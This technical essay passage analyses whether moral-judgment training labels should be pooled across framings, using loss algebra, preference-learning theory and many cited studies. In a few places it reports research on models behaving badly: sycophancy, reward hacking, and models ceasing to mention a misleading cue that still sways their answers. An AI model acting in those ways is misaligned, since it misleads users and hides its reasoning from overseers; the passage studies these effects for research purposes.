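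Separate queries avoid that problem but need good rewrites. A system that turns "killed the sailor" into "let the sailor die" changes the act as well as the wording. It also can't restore a fact the user left out, such as whether the sailor would have died anyway. And the user's preferred wording still has some influence if every rewrite keeps the same loaded details.

If the model were perfectly trained and the rewrites were good, its separate answers for cases A, B and C would match the label of each version, and their equally weighted average would be 50% every time.

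For case A, averaging gives the user 50% with either verb, so the user can no longer change the answer by switching verbs, which is what defenders of averaging want. The 50% is still a summary of divided opinion and doesn't settle whether the officer was right. For case B, averaging changes nothing, and the separate predictions show that opinion is evenly split under both wordings.

Averaging makes the answer worse for case C. A user who describes one version of the case wants a verdict on that version, but the average gives 50% to both. That is 20 points too low for the man who had no other way to get the child to hospital, and 20 points too high for the man who knew an ambulance had arrived and took the car anyway. To avoid this, the system has to average over the verbs in A but not over the presence of the ambulance in C. The model's outputs are the same for A and C, so the system needs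 the relevance judgments, either from the builder's records or from someone who makes them for each new question.

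## Training on one label pooled over framings

A builder who pools must still choose which texts get the pooled label. The builder can label every version of a case, so that the model trains on both the "saving" and the "killing" text of case A with a target of 50%, or label one standard wording and leave the other versions out of the training data. Both count as pooling, but only labelling every version trains the model to ignore the framing.

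### Labelling every version

Suppose the model predicts m₁ for one version and m₂ for the other, and m̄ is the average of the two. If the builder trains with squared error and weights the versions equally, the average loss against the pooled label p̄ is

½(m₁ − p̄)² + ½(m₂ − p̄)² = (m̄ − p̄)² + ¼(m₁ − m₂)²

The term (m̄ − p̄)² is zero when the model's average is right, and ¼(m₁ − m₂)² is zero when the model has no framing gap. A model that reproduces the readers' verdicts on case A, at 70% and 30%, has the right average. Its whole loss of 0.04 comes from the gap, so training shrinks the gap. Training with cross-entropy also moves both versions toward 50%, because the loss for each is lowest there.

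Penalising only the gap between framings would not work, because a model can close the gap by giving every question the same answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, wanted a model that reads chest X-rays to answer "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" identically. When they trained it only to match its predictions across rephrasings, it learned to say "Yes" to every question. Adding a loss term for the correct answer fixed this. The share of questions on which a rephrasing changed the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop that could be chance. A pooled label has this safeguard built in, because it specifies which answer the model should give under every framing.

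Other methods equalise a model's answers without any human label. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have the model answer each version many times and reward answers that move that version's rate of a given answer towards a target. One variant uses the model's average rate over all the versions as the target. Suppose a model answers "permissible" 80% of the time for "saving" and 40% of the time for "killing", so the target is 60%. For "saving", each "permissible" then gets a reward of −(0.8 − 0.6)(1 − 0.8) = −0.04, and each "wrong" gets −(0.8 − 0.6)(0 − 0.8) = +0.16. This closes the gap at 60%, whereas a pooled human label would close it at 50%. Imran and colleagues used a different target in their experiments, the model's rate on a prompt without the misleading cue. Such a prompt is rarely available for moral framings,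 because every description of the officer's act uses some verb.

### Labelling one wording

If the builder keeps only the "saving" text and gives it the pooled 50%, the model has no target for "killing", so its answer there depends on what it learned elsewhere. If it already divides the odds of "permissible" by 5.4 when "killing" replaces "saving", which is the size of the effect in case A, it will answer 50% to "saving" and about 16% to "killing". The two answers still differ by 34 points, and neither matches what readers of that text said.

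Models often fail to carry an answer from one wording to another. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small language models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on reworded multiple-choice questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a less visible failure, in which average accuracy stays fairly stable under rewording while the answers to individual questions fluctuate. Both papers give reason to doubt that training a model on the label for one wording will carry over to other wordings, though neither studies pooled moral labels.

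Labelling every version has a milder form of the same problem, because it covers only the kinds of framing in the dataset. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports that image models became stable mainly under the transformation they had trained on. Training on rotated and sheared images also made models steadier when an image was flipped, but training on flips did not help with rotation or shear. By analogy, pooling over "saving" and "killing" may do little to keep verdicts stable when "you" is changed to "John" or the dilemmas are reordered.

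Cases collected in a single wording can also bring the framing effect back, because their labels reflect the verdicts for that wording alone and aren't averaged over framings. If a dataset has thousands of such cases, some with "saving" and some with "killing", the model can learn from them that "killing" lowers approval.

### Sampling verdicts instead of averaging them

A builder who has stored individual verdicts doesn't have to convert them into percentages. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) studied a method that draws one answer at random from an example's recorded distribution at the start of each pass through the data and trains on it as a hard label. They prove that this has the same expected objective as training on the soft label, for the same reason that seven examples labelled "permissible" and three labelled "wrong" are equivalent to a soft label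 of 70%. The individual training steps are noisier, with a variance of q(1 − q), where q is the recorded share, so the noise is largest when opinion is evenly divided.

They tested the method on 10,000 photographs, each of which many people had sorted into one of ten categories. Cross-entropy against the full range of human answers was 0.505 with sampled labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels. With only five answers per photograph, sampling did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586), but this advantage is tentative because each setting had five runs.

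The proof applies to whatever distribution the verdicts come from. To train on a pooled label, the builder has to draw each text's verdict from all the verdicts on the case, so the "saving" text will sometimes be paired with the verdict of someone who read "killing". If the builder pairs each text only with verdicts from people who read it, the labels are still frame-conditional.

Shuffling the verdicts among the versions of a case pools them, but one shuffle is not enough when there are few respondents. With 10 verdicts per version, evenly divided overall, a single shuffle leaves a random gap between the versions with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, and a flexible model can learn that gap. Making fresh draws on every training pass avoids this. In the photograph experiment, the loss rose from 0.503 with fresh draws to 0.669 when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same draws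 for 50 passes. The verdicts also have to be shuffled only within a case. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the distributions among different photographs, accuracy fell to 12%, little better than guessing among ten categories.

### Soft labels against majority labels

Good evidence supports recording the split in opinion, not only the majority, whether or not a builder pools labels. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on three tasks, once with soft labels and once with majority labels from the same annotations. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the classifiers' predictions were from people's answers. This is the part of cross-entropy that falls to zero when a prediction matches the recorded distribution.

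| Task | People per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Distance, majority labels | Distance, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| How polite a text is | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| What a photograph shows | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to people's answers on all three tasks without significantly reducing accuracy on any of them. (The paper reports an average reduction in distance of 32%, but the individual reductions it gives are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%.) The models also became more uncertain on the items that divided people. On the sentence task, however, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's disagreement rose only from 0.13 to 0.28, so the models' uncertainty was still a poor guide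 to where people disagree.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, point out that some earlier studies exaggerated how much soft labels improve accuracy, because asking several people to label an item can correct a wrong original label, which helps whether or not the new label is soft. They collected fresh labels for images of digits from 480 people and compared soft labels with the new majority labels instead of the original labels. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, soft labels still added 1 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The larger benefits were better calibration on difficult images and more stable training. The comparison by Singh and colleagues avoids this problem because both kinds of label came from the same annotations.

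These studies concern disagreement between annotators, not framing. They support recording 70% instead of "permissible" for the readers of one text, but they do not test whether to average that 70% with the 30% from another text. If anything, Singh and colleagues' argument favours separate labels. They hold that the right target for an ambiguous item is the distribution of answers people give to it, and pooling case A would produce a 50/50 split that neither group of readers gave. A builder who pools anyway should still use soft labels, because a majority label for case A would depend on a single vote.

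### When the data are comparisons

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons instead of verdicts. An annotator sees two replies and picks the better one, and a model learns a score u for each reply such that

P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If the data do not record the framing the annotator saw, each option gets one score for all framings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

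Training on pooled labels can give a higher score to the option that is worse on average. Suppose a and b are two replies to someone who has confessed to breaking a promise. Reply a is better by 1 unit in 60% of framings, b is better by 5 units in the other 40%, and annotators always pick the better reply. Reply a wins 60% of the comparisons, so the model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But b is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

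More comparisons would not help. If b's advantage were 1 unit instead of 5, annotators would make exactly the same choices, yet the average would favour a by 0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree if the framing shifts each option's utility independently and by amounts drawn from the same distribution, which is a fairly natural condition. The example doesn't meet it, because a's advantage would then vary symmetrically around its average, and it does not.

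A builder who wants the average can ask annotators to rate each reply on a scale, since ordinary regression on ratings converges to average utility. The average isn't obviously the right goal, though. A method that ignores strength of feeling limits the damage one emotive wording can do if that wording is the source of b's 5-unit advantage. But if the advantage comes from a fact that matters a great deal, as the aid programme did for low-income students, the method neglects the people with most at stake.

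Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called *distributional preference learning*. The model learns a range of utilities for each option instead of one score, for instance a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a beats b becomes

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A large σ is a warning that something missing from the data affects the choices. They tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which was which. The share of the variation in utility that the text of the replies could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. The warning was also useful in practice. An ordinary model preferred the harmful reply to 25% of prompts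 designed to elicit one. A version of the new model that judged each reply by the low end of its range did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower.

The method cannot recover the missing average. In the two-reply example, the data contain only one number, 60%, and Φ(x) = 0.6 requires x to be about 0.25, so the method still gives a the higher mean utility (μ_a > μ_b). The formula also treats the utilities of the two options as independent, although a framing may well change both, and a framing that raises both equally does not affect the choices. The builder also cannot tell from a large σ which framing caused it or whether that framing should have mattered.

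### Steadier answers and larger samples

Pooling verdicts across framings reduces sampling error because each label draws on more respondents. If 10 respondents judge each of two versions, the pooled label uses 20 verdicts. Suppose the true shares are 54.5% and 45.5%, a 9-point gap that matches the corrected average for wording effects. A label from one version's 10 respondents will typically miss that version's true share by 16 points. The pooled label will typically miss it by 12, even though it estimates the average of the two shares.

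Pooling is more accurate when the true gap between versions is smaller than about √(0.5/n), where n is the number of respondents per version and opinion is fairly evenly divided. This threshold is 22 points for n = 10 and 7 points for n = 100. A builder with few respondents may therefore do better with pooled labels for ordinary wording effects, even if the only aim is to predict what readers of each version will say. In case A, where the gap is 40 points, pooling would raise the typical error from 14 points to 22.

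For a model that gives advice, the main advantage of a pooled label is that users can't change its verdict by choosing a different verb. Training of this kind makes models more consistent. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on reworded questions made small models as consistent as much larger ones. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond identically with and without irrelevant additions such as leading questions, which made it less susceptible to them. Instructing a model is less dependable. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not consistently reduce its effect on their judgments.

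Imran and colleagues found that training a model to reproduce its whole response to a neutral prompt made it less likely to mention a misleading cue, even on questions where the cue still changed its answer. Their own method, which rewards only the final answer, mostly avoided this. If a model also explains its verdicts, the builder should therefore apply the pooled label to the verdict and not train on the reasoning, so that any remaining influence of the wording might show up there.

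Training a model to be more consistent can also make it worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that had learned some form of bad behaviour. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but tended to increase sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These methods take their targets from the model itself, so a pooled human label should be less likely to reinforce the model's faults. A pooled label can still make a model consistently wrong if the people who supplied the verdicts shared a mistake.

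### Differences that disappear

Pooling makes the unstable verdicts in case A look like the even disagreement in case B. Rewording the question does not help tell them apart, because the model's answer stays at 50%.

Averages can hide effects in this way even when nobody trains on them. *Say It Another Way* (2025) describes a test of language models on questions about social groups. Rephrasings that changed the grammatical voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation, but the average over all the rephrasings masked effects like these. The testers could go back and separate the results by type of rephrasing, but a model trained on the average has no access to the separate figures.

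Pooling does more serious harm in case C, where it trains the model to disregard the ambulance. The penalty ¼(m₁ − m₂)² applies to any difference between the two predictions, whatever caused it. A model that learns from many such pairs that it doesn't matter whether help was already available could apply this to a new case about breaking into a pharmacy or ignoring a quarantine.

### Ignoring more than intended

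Even if every pooled pair differed only in wording, training a model to ignore those differences might make it ignore others that matter. Researchers on image recognition call this *excessive invariance*. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that neural networks overreact to irrelevant changes in an image and also fail to react to many changes that alter what it shows. They traced this insensitivity partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not push a network to use every relevant feature once some suffice.

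Training for stability can make the problem worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained to keep their answer under small changes to an image. The stabilised classifiers were easier to fool with changes that altered the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains why this can go unnoticed. A model can ignore changes large enough to alter an image's meaning and still score well if the test set contains no such changes. Moral test sets have the same weakness if their labels are also pooled, because a model that ignores the ambulance then matches the label for case C exactly.

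Language models can also ignore changes that matter. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls this fault obstinacy and its opposite fickleness, and proposes training against both at once. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited programming tasks and ran the code that six leading models wrote in response. With 90% of the task description removed, the models still produced code that passed the original tests in 85% of cases, presumably because they recognised a familiar problem. They also often ignored edits that changed what the task required. Nobody had trained these models specifically to ignore rewording, so the experiment shows that obstinacy occurs but not that pooling causes it.

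Work on social bias is more relevant to this question. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which have answers that depend on the group. One example is which headwear an employer may have to accommodate for religious reasons. Existing methods for reducing bias sometimes made models worse at recognising these differences.

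The most direct evidence comes from Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, and sorted them by whether the difference should affect the response. In one experiment they trained a model on both kinds of pair but penalised differences in its responses only where race or gender was irrelevant. On multiple-choice questions that required treating groups differently, their main method still did worse than ordinary training. Results were better on open-ended questions of that kind, where other language models rated the responses about as highly as before training, and the model used the relevant information as much as an ordinarily trained one did.

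The experiment's penalty had the same aim as the gap term in the pooled loss, although it concerned race and gender rather than moral framings and did not use pooled verdicts. The model became worse at some distinctions that the penalty did not target. A builder who pools every pair, including ones like case C, penalizes relevant differences directly and should expect the model's ability to draw distinctions to decline further. Checking only that the model's answers are stable would not reveal this decline because, as *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a model that gave the same generic response to everything would look perfectly stable.

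## Pooling only the framings judged irrelevant

Full pooling fails on case C because it treats the ambulance as if it were a choice of verb. *Selective pooling* averages verdicts only over versions whose differences someone has judged irrelevant. The builder sorts the versions of each case into groups, putting two versions together if the difference between them is irrelevant and apart if it is relevant. Every version in group g then gets the same label:

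p(v|x,g) = Σ_{f in g} w(f) p(v|x,f) / Σ_{f in g} w(f)

Dividing by the group's total weight makes the shares add up to 1. If all the versions are in one group, the result is the ordinary pooled label. If each version is in its own group, the weights cancel and the result is p(v|x,f), the frame-conditional label. Full pooling and full separation are therefore the two extremes of one procedure, and a builder who has stored the verdicts separately can move between them by regrouping the versions.

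Both versions of case A go into one group and get a label of 50%. Both versions of case B also share a group and keep their 50%. The versions of case C go into separate groups and keep their 70% and 30%. A model trained on these labels learns to change its verdict for the ambulance but not for the verb. As under full pooling, it can't tell A from B.

Many cases will mix both kinds of difference. Suppose the builder also varies the verb in case C, so that the man either "borrows" or "takes" the car, and every version states that he returned it that evening. With invented figures, the shares saying "permissible" might be:

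| | "Borrows" | "Takes" | Label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ambulance | 78% | 62% | 70% |
| Ambulance had arrived | 38% | 22% | 30% |

The variance between the four versions is 0.0464, of which 0.04 comes from the ambulance and 0.0064 from the verb. Selective pooling discards only the 0.0064, whereas full pooling would discard the full 0.0464. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, similarly average model measurements over question forms and the order of the options but keep changes of context separate.

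### Disputed differences

The grouping rule has no place for a pair labelled "disputed", such as the story of the captain and the villagers told about "you" or about "Jim". Take a disputed pair with the familiar shares of 70% and 30%. The builder has at least three possible targets:

| Target | Version 1 | Version 2 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | 70% | 30% | The difference is relevant |
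| Range | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% | Any answer between the two is acceptable |
| Mixture with r = 0.5 | 60% | 40% | The difference is as likely to be relevant as not |

Separate labels teach the model the whole gap, exactly as if nobody disputed it.

The builder trains on a range by penalising only predictions that fall outside it. This avoids having to say how likely the difference is to be relevant, but it teaches the model very little. Predictions of 70% and 30% fall inside the range, but so do 50% and 50%, or 30% and 70%, which reverse what people said. The model's behaviour inside the range depends on whatever else it has learned. The builder could instead train it to report both ends, so that a user sees "30% to 70%". This represents the dispute honestly but doesn't show the user which description led to which verdict.

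Ranges also don't record which answers belong together. Someone who thinks self-knowledge matters will expect a gap between the answers for "you" and "Jim" in many stories, while someone who thinks it doesn't will expect no gap in any of them. A separate range for each story allows a gap in one and none in the next. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make a similar objection to distributional preference learning, which gives each option its own range of utilities. Instead of marginalizing, they keep a set of reward functions, each of which scores every option consistently from one point of view.

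Their method starts with many random candidates. It shuffles the recorded comparisons and goes through them one at a time, discarding every candidate that gets the current comparison wrong, unless all of them do. When two groups of annotators contradict each other, the comparison that comes first in the shuffle determines which candidates survive, so repeated shuffles preserve candidates that suit different groups. The method then makes small random changes to the survivors to produce candidates for the next round. It aims for a set of *Pareto-optimal* candidates, meaning that no rival gets all the same comparisons right plus at least one more.

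Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data. When they averaged the set's scores, the harmful reply came out ahead on 17.6% of the prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary model, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.1%. Using the low end of the set's scores instead lowered the harmful share to 15.0%. The best form of distributional preference learning, used in the same way, did slightly better at 13.4%.

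A builder could likewise keep one model that treats every disputed change of person as relevant and another that treats none of them as relevant. The disputed pairs are already known from the relevance judgments, so the builder wouldn't need a random search to find them. Someone would still have to decide which model answers the user, or show both answers.

The mixture produces a single target. Let r be the probability that the difference is relevant. If it is, version f should get its own share p_f, and if it isn't, the version should get the pooled share p̄. The weighted average of the two is

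r p_f + (1 − r) p̄ = p̄ + r(p_f − p̄)

so the mixture multiplies the framing gap by r. With r = 0.5, labels of 70% and 30% become 60% and 40%. For the undergraduates who judged the captain's offer, 19% and 53% would become 27.5% and 44.5%.

This target is a compromise that is wrong whichever side of the dispute is right, but it minimises the expected squared error. With r = 0.5, a label of 60% for version 1 is off by 10 points either way, for an expected squared error of 0.01. A label of 70% or 50% is exactly right half the time and 20 points off the other half, for an expected squared error of 0.02. The calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. It also requires a value for r. The obvious source is the share of reviewers who called the difference relevant, but that share measures how popular a view is rather than how likely it is to be true.

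The mixture is a reasonable choice for a model that reports percentages. It helps little if the model reports only the majority verdict, because when the pooled share is 50%, that verdict still flips with the framing for any r above zero. Such a model would do better to tell the user that people dispute whether the difference in framing matters.

### Shrinking gaps that may be chance

Keeping framings separate leaves fewer respondents per label, so some of the gaps that remain after grouping will be sampling noise. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which multiplies each observed gap by a factor between 0 and 1.

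Write the observed gap as D = δ + e, where δ is the true gap and e is the sampling error. Suppose that true gaps average zero across cases, with variance τ², and that the error has variance s² and is unrelated to the true gap. The best factor k is the one that brings kD closest to δ on average. The expected squared error is

E[(kD − δ)²] = k²(τ² + s²) − 2kτ² + τ²

and it is lowest where its slope with respect to k, 2k(τ² + s²) − 2τ², equals zero. That gives

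k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This is the share of the variation in observed gaps that reflects real differences. Psychologists who design tests call it *reliability*, and Chew and colleagues apply the underlying model of measurement error to data labelling.

Suppose true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, so τ² = 0.01. With 10 respondents per version and opinion fairly evenly divided, s² is about 0.25/10 + 0.25/10 = 0.05. The factor is then 0.01/0.06, or one sixth, so an observed gap of 40 points shrinks to about 7, and labels of 70% and 30% become roughly 53% and 47%. With 400 respondents per version, s² is 0.00125 and the factor is 0.89. The gap then shrinks only to about 36 points, and the labels become 68% and 32%.

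The builder can estimate τ² from the dataset by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of all the observed gaps. If the observed gaps have a variance of 0.06 and sampling error accounts for 0.05 with 10 respondents per version, τ² is 0.01. If the true gaps don't average zero, each observed gap should shrink towards the average gap instead. With an average of 9 points and a factor of one sixth, a 40-point gap becomes 9 + 31/6, or about 14 points.

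The estimate should not mix changes of wording with changes of fact. Most changes of wording have small effects, so a τ of 10 points may suit them. That τ is too small for case C, where it would shrink the ambulance's 40-point effect to 7 points and nearly pool the two versions. If relevant facts typically shift verdicts by more, with a τ of 30 points, the factor for 10 respondents is 0.09/0.14 and the 40-point gap shrinks only to about 26.

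For a disputed pair, both factors apply, so the gap becomes r × k × D. With r = 0.5 and 10 respondents per version, a 40-point gap shrinks to about 3 points. The builder should store r and k separately, because collecting more verdicts raises k towards 1 but doesn't change r. In a large enough sample, shrinkage would barely reduce the gap in case A, and only the relevance judgment would remove it from the label.

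### Can a model learn both lessons?

Selective pooling is useful only if a model can learn to ignore some differences while still responding to others. The work on excessive invariance gives some reason to doubt that models can do this. Most of the evidence that they can comes from robots and from *reward models*, which score a chatbot's replies or a robot's actions so that another model can learn from the scores.

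*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the cleanest test, using robots that follow written instructions. On a set of tasks where only the instruction identifies what the robot should do, rewording it cut the success rate by 36.8 percentage points. After training in which paraphrases of an instruction shared its target, rewording cut the rate by only 4.0 points. A control model that had the same amount of training on the original wordings still lost 43.6 points, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement. The retrained robot still relied on the instruction, since it never carried out the original task when given the instruction for a different one. This amounts to selective pooling, although it is much easier to judge whether two instructions call for the same action than whether two descriptions of a killing call for the same verdict.

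Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, put both lessons into one loss for a reward model. A language model first lists the qualities that make a reply good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites replies to be better or worse in one of those respects, and each rewrite forms a pair with the original in which one reply should score higher. Other pairs get a "tie" label. If Δ is the difference between the scores of two replies and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), the loss is

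L = − Σ_relevant log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ_tied [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum also includes the original human comparisons, where Δ is the better reply's score minus the worse reply's. It falls as Δ increases. The second is the cross-entropy against a 50/50 label, and it is lowest when the two scores are equal. The number λ sets the balance between them and was 1 in the experiments.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies, this training raised one model's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method for making reward models robust reached 82.5%. The new method was also more accurate under 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or stray punctuation. With another base model, however, it scored 61.7% on difficult chat questions, compared with 64.8% for the earlier method.

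In the comparison of variants, training on relevant differences alone did worse than training that also included tied pairs of any kind. Learning what matters didn't teach the model to ignore everything else, so a dataset made only of pairs like case C would probably leave the effect of the verb in place. Srivastava and colleagues made most of their tied pairs by attaching two replies to an unrelated question, so that neither reply was useful. They distrusted paraphrases because a rewrite can accidentally change content that matters.

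*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes another approach, a reward model with one internal representation for features that should affect the score and a second for features that should not. When the researchers planted a sycophantic phrase as a false cue, this model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model.

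Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, trained models to score a robot's progress from 1 to 5 from recordings. To the ordinary prediction error, they added a penalty of λ times the variance of the scores that one recording gets under different wordings of the goal. Rewording the goal from an action to an end state switched the score between failing and passing for 20% of recordings before training and 5.7% afterwards.

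That comparison probably overstates the penalty's benefit. The starting model's average error was about one point, similar to that of models not trained to score robots, so some of the gain must come from learning the task. A separate model of similar size that had learned the task without the penalty gave contradictory scores for 8.6% of recordings. Compared with that model, the penalty still seems to help with large rewordings but not with synonym substitutions, where the rates were 4.2% with the penalty and 3.4% without it.

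Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, worked only on sensitivity. They built more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two replies depends entirely on a stated context. For an essay on pineapple as a pizza topping, one reply is better for a nutrition student and the other for a business student. Training on these pairs raised a model's accuracy on new prompts of the same kind from 75% to 96% when the context was a short scenario. On a dataset from another group, accuracy rose from 68% to 79%.

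They also tested whether models apply an unusual context, in which the replies should be nonsense and the ratings random. A model that does so should agree with people's normal preferences half the time. The original model agreed 67% of the time on one dataset and 81% on another, and the retrained one 54% on both. However, the paired examples contain only contexts that ought to reverse the preference. Training on them alone doesn't teach a model to ignore a context that ought not to count, so a builder would need to add pairs like case A.

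None of these models judged moral cases. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) came closer in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, where they trained a small language model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged better. They scored a tie when its preference between two arguments depended on which it read first. On ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% after. But the trained model accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of posts asking for advice, up from 5.2%, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

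That experiment rewarded the model for good arguments, not for matching human verdicts, so it didn't test selective pooling. But it shows that a model can become more consistent under one kind of framing and easier to sway under another. A builder who wants a model to ignore wording, order and point of view should include examples of all three in the pooled groups.

The builder should also check the average within each group. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe, giving every paraphrase of a reply the same target. When the target was the mean of the model's own scores, verdicts became more stable but accuracy fell, by 0.7% of its starting value in the larger models, because the mean pushed scores towards "safe". A target shifted away from a few unusual scores raised accuracy by 2.8%. A mean of human verdicts avoids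 that problem, but an outlier can still distort it. If three versions are at 70% and a fourth is at 30%, the group's label is 60%, which matches none of them. The fourth version may convey something the others don't, and the builder should find out whether it does before pooling it.

### When the groups are wrong

If the builder wrongly judges the ambulance irrelevant, case C gets 50% on both versions. If the builder wrongly judges the verb relevant, case A keeps 70% and 30%. Each label is 20 points from where it should be in both cases, but the second mistake is easier to repair after training, so a builder who is unsure should label the versions separately.

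Jeung and colleagues followed a strict rule of this kind. Three language models compared each paraphrase with the original instruction, and the researchers discarded it if any model flagged a difference in meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, human annotators objected to 25, and the models flagged 24 of those. The models also rejected 17 (9%) of the 185 that the annotators had accepted, a modest loss given that only one bad paraphrase got through. Moral descriptions would surely produce more disagreement among the checkers, so the strict rule would leave more of those descriptions ungrouped.

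Even when a framing is correctly judged irrelevant, it can be hard to make a model ignore it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that its corrections worked less well against paraphrasing than against planted phrases, probably because the features that paraphrasing disturbs also carry legitimate meaning. The connotations of "kill" are similarly hard to separate from its description of the act.

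Some methods give less weight to suspicious training examples instead of grouping the versions. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) changed surface features of the preferred reply in each comparison, measured how far the reward model's preference shifted, and gave less weight to comparisons where it shifted a lot. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 69.0% to 73.1%. When they measured the shifts only once, before training, accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training, because the outdated measurements led them to give good examples too little weight.

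Errors can also accumulate when every individual judgment looks sound. Consider four descriptions of the officer's act in case A:

- He sealed the compartment, and a sailor inside drowned.
- He sealed a sailor inside the compartment, who drowned.
- He shut a sailor in to drown.
- He drowned a sailor.

Each line is close to the one before it, so a reviewer who sees only neighbouring pairs might mark every change irrelevant. But in the first line the death is a side effect of closing a door, and in the last it could be the officer's aim. Grouping requires irrelevance to be *transitive*, so that if the first description matches the second and the second matches the third, the first matches the third. Judgments about pairs don't guarantee this. A builder who merges every pair marked "irrelevant" can put all four descriptions in one group and train a model to disregard whether the officer meant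 to kill.

The builder can't stop the drift by limiting how many words change, either. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of a request about the hunting behaviour of cats, which becomes a different request when "sleeping" replaces "hunting". A better safeguard is to compare every version with a single reference text, as Jeung and colleagues did. Two versions can still differ more from each other than either does from the reference. Comparing every pair would catch that, but ten versions need 45 comparisons instead of nine. For important cases, the extra work is probably worth it.

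The most serious objection to selective pooling is that grouping the framings builds the designers' moral views into the labels. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) holds that a reward model should score a reply regardless of the user's characteristics. Pitis and colleagues hold that the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. A designer who followed the first principle would pool two versions of a question that differ only in whether the user is a doctor, while one who agreed with Pitis and colleagues would keep them apart. Moral theories also disagree about which differences matter. Sauter and Schirmer treat whether the people in danger are strangers or one's own family as morally relevant, while a strict utilitarian might not.

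These choices can change a label a great deal. Suppose 90%, 50% and 10% of respondents call an act permissible in three versions of a case. The second version's label is 70% if the builder groups it with the first version, but 30% if the builder groups it with the third. The same responses can therefore produce a majority for or against permissibility.

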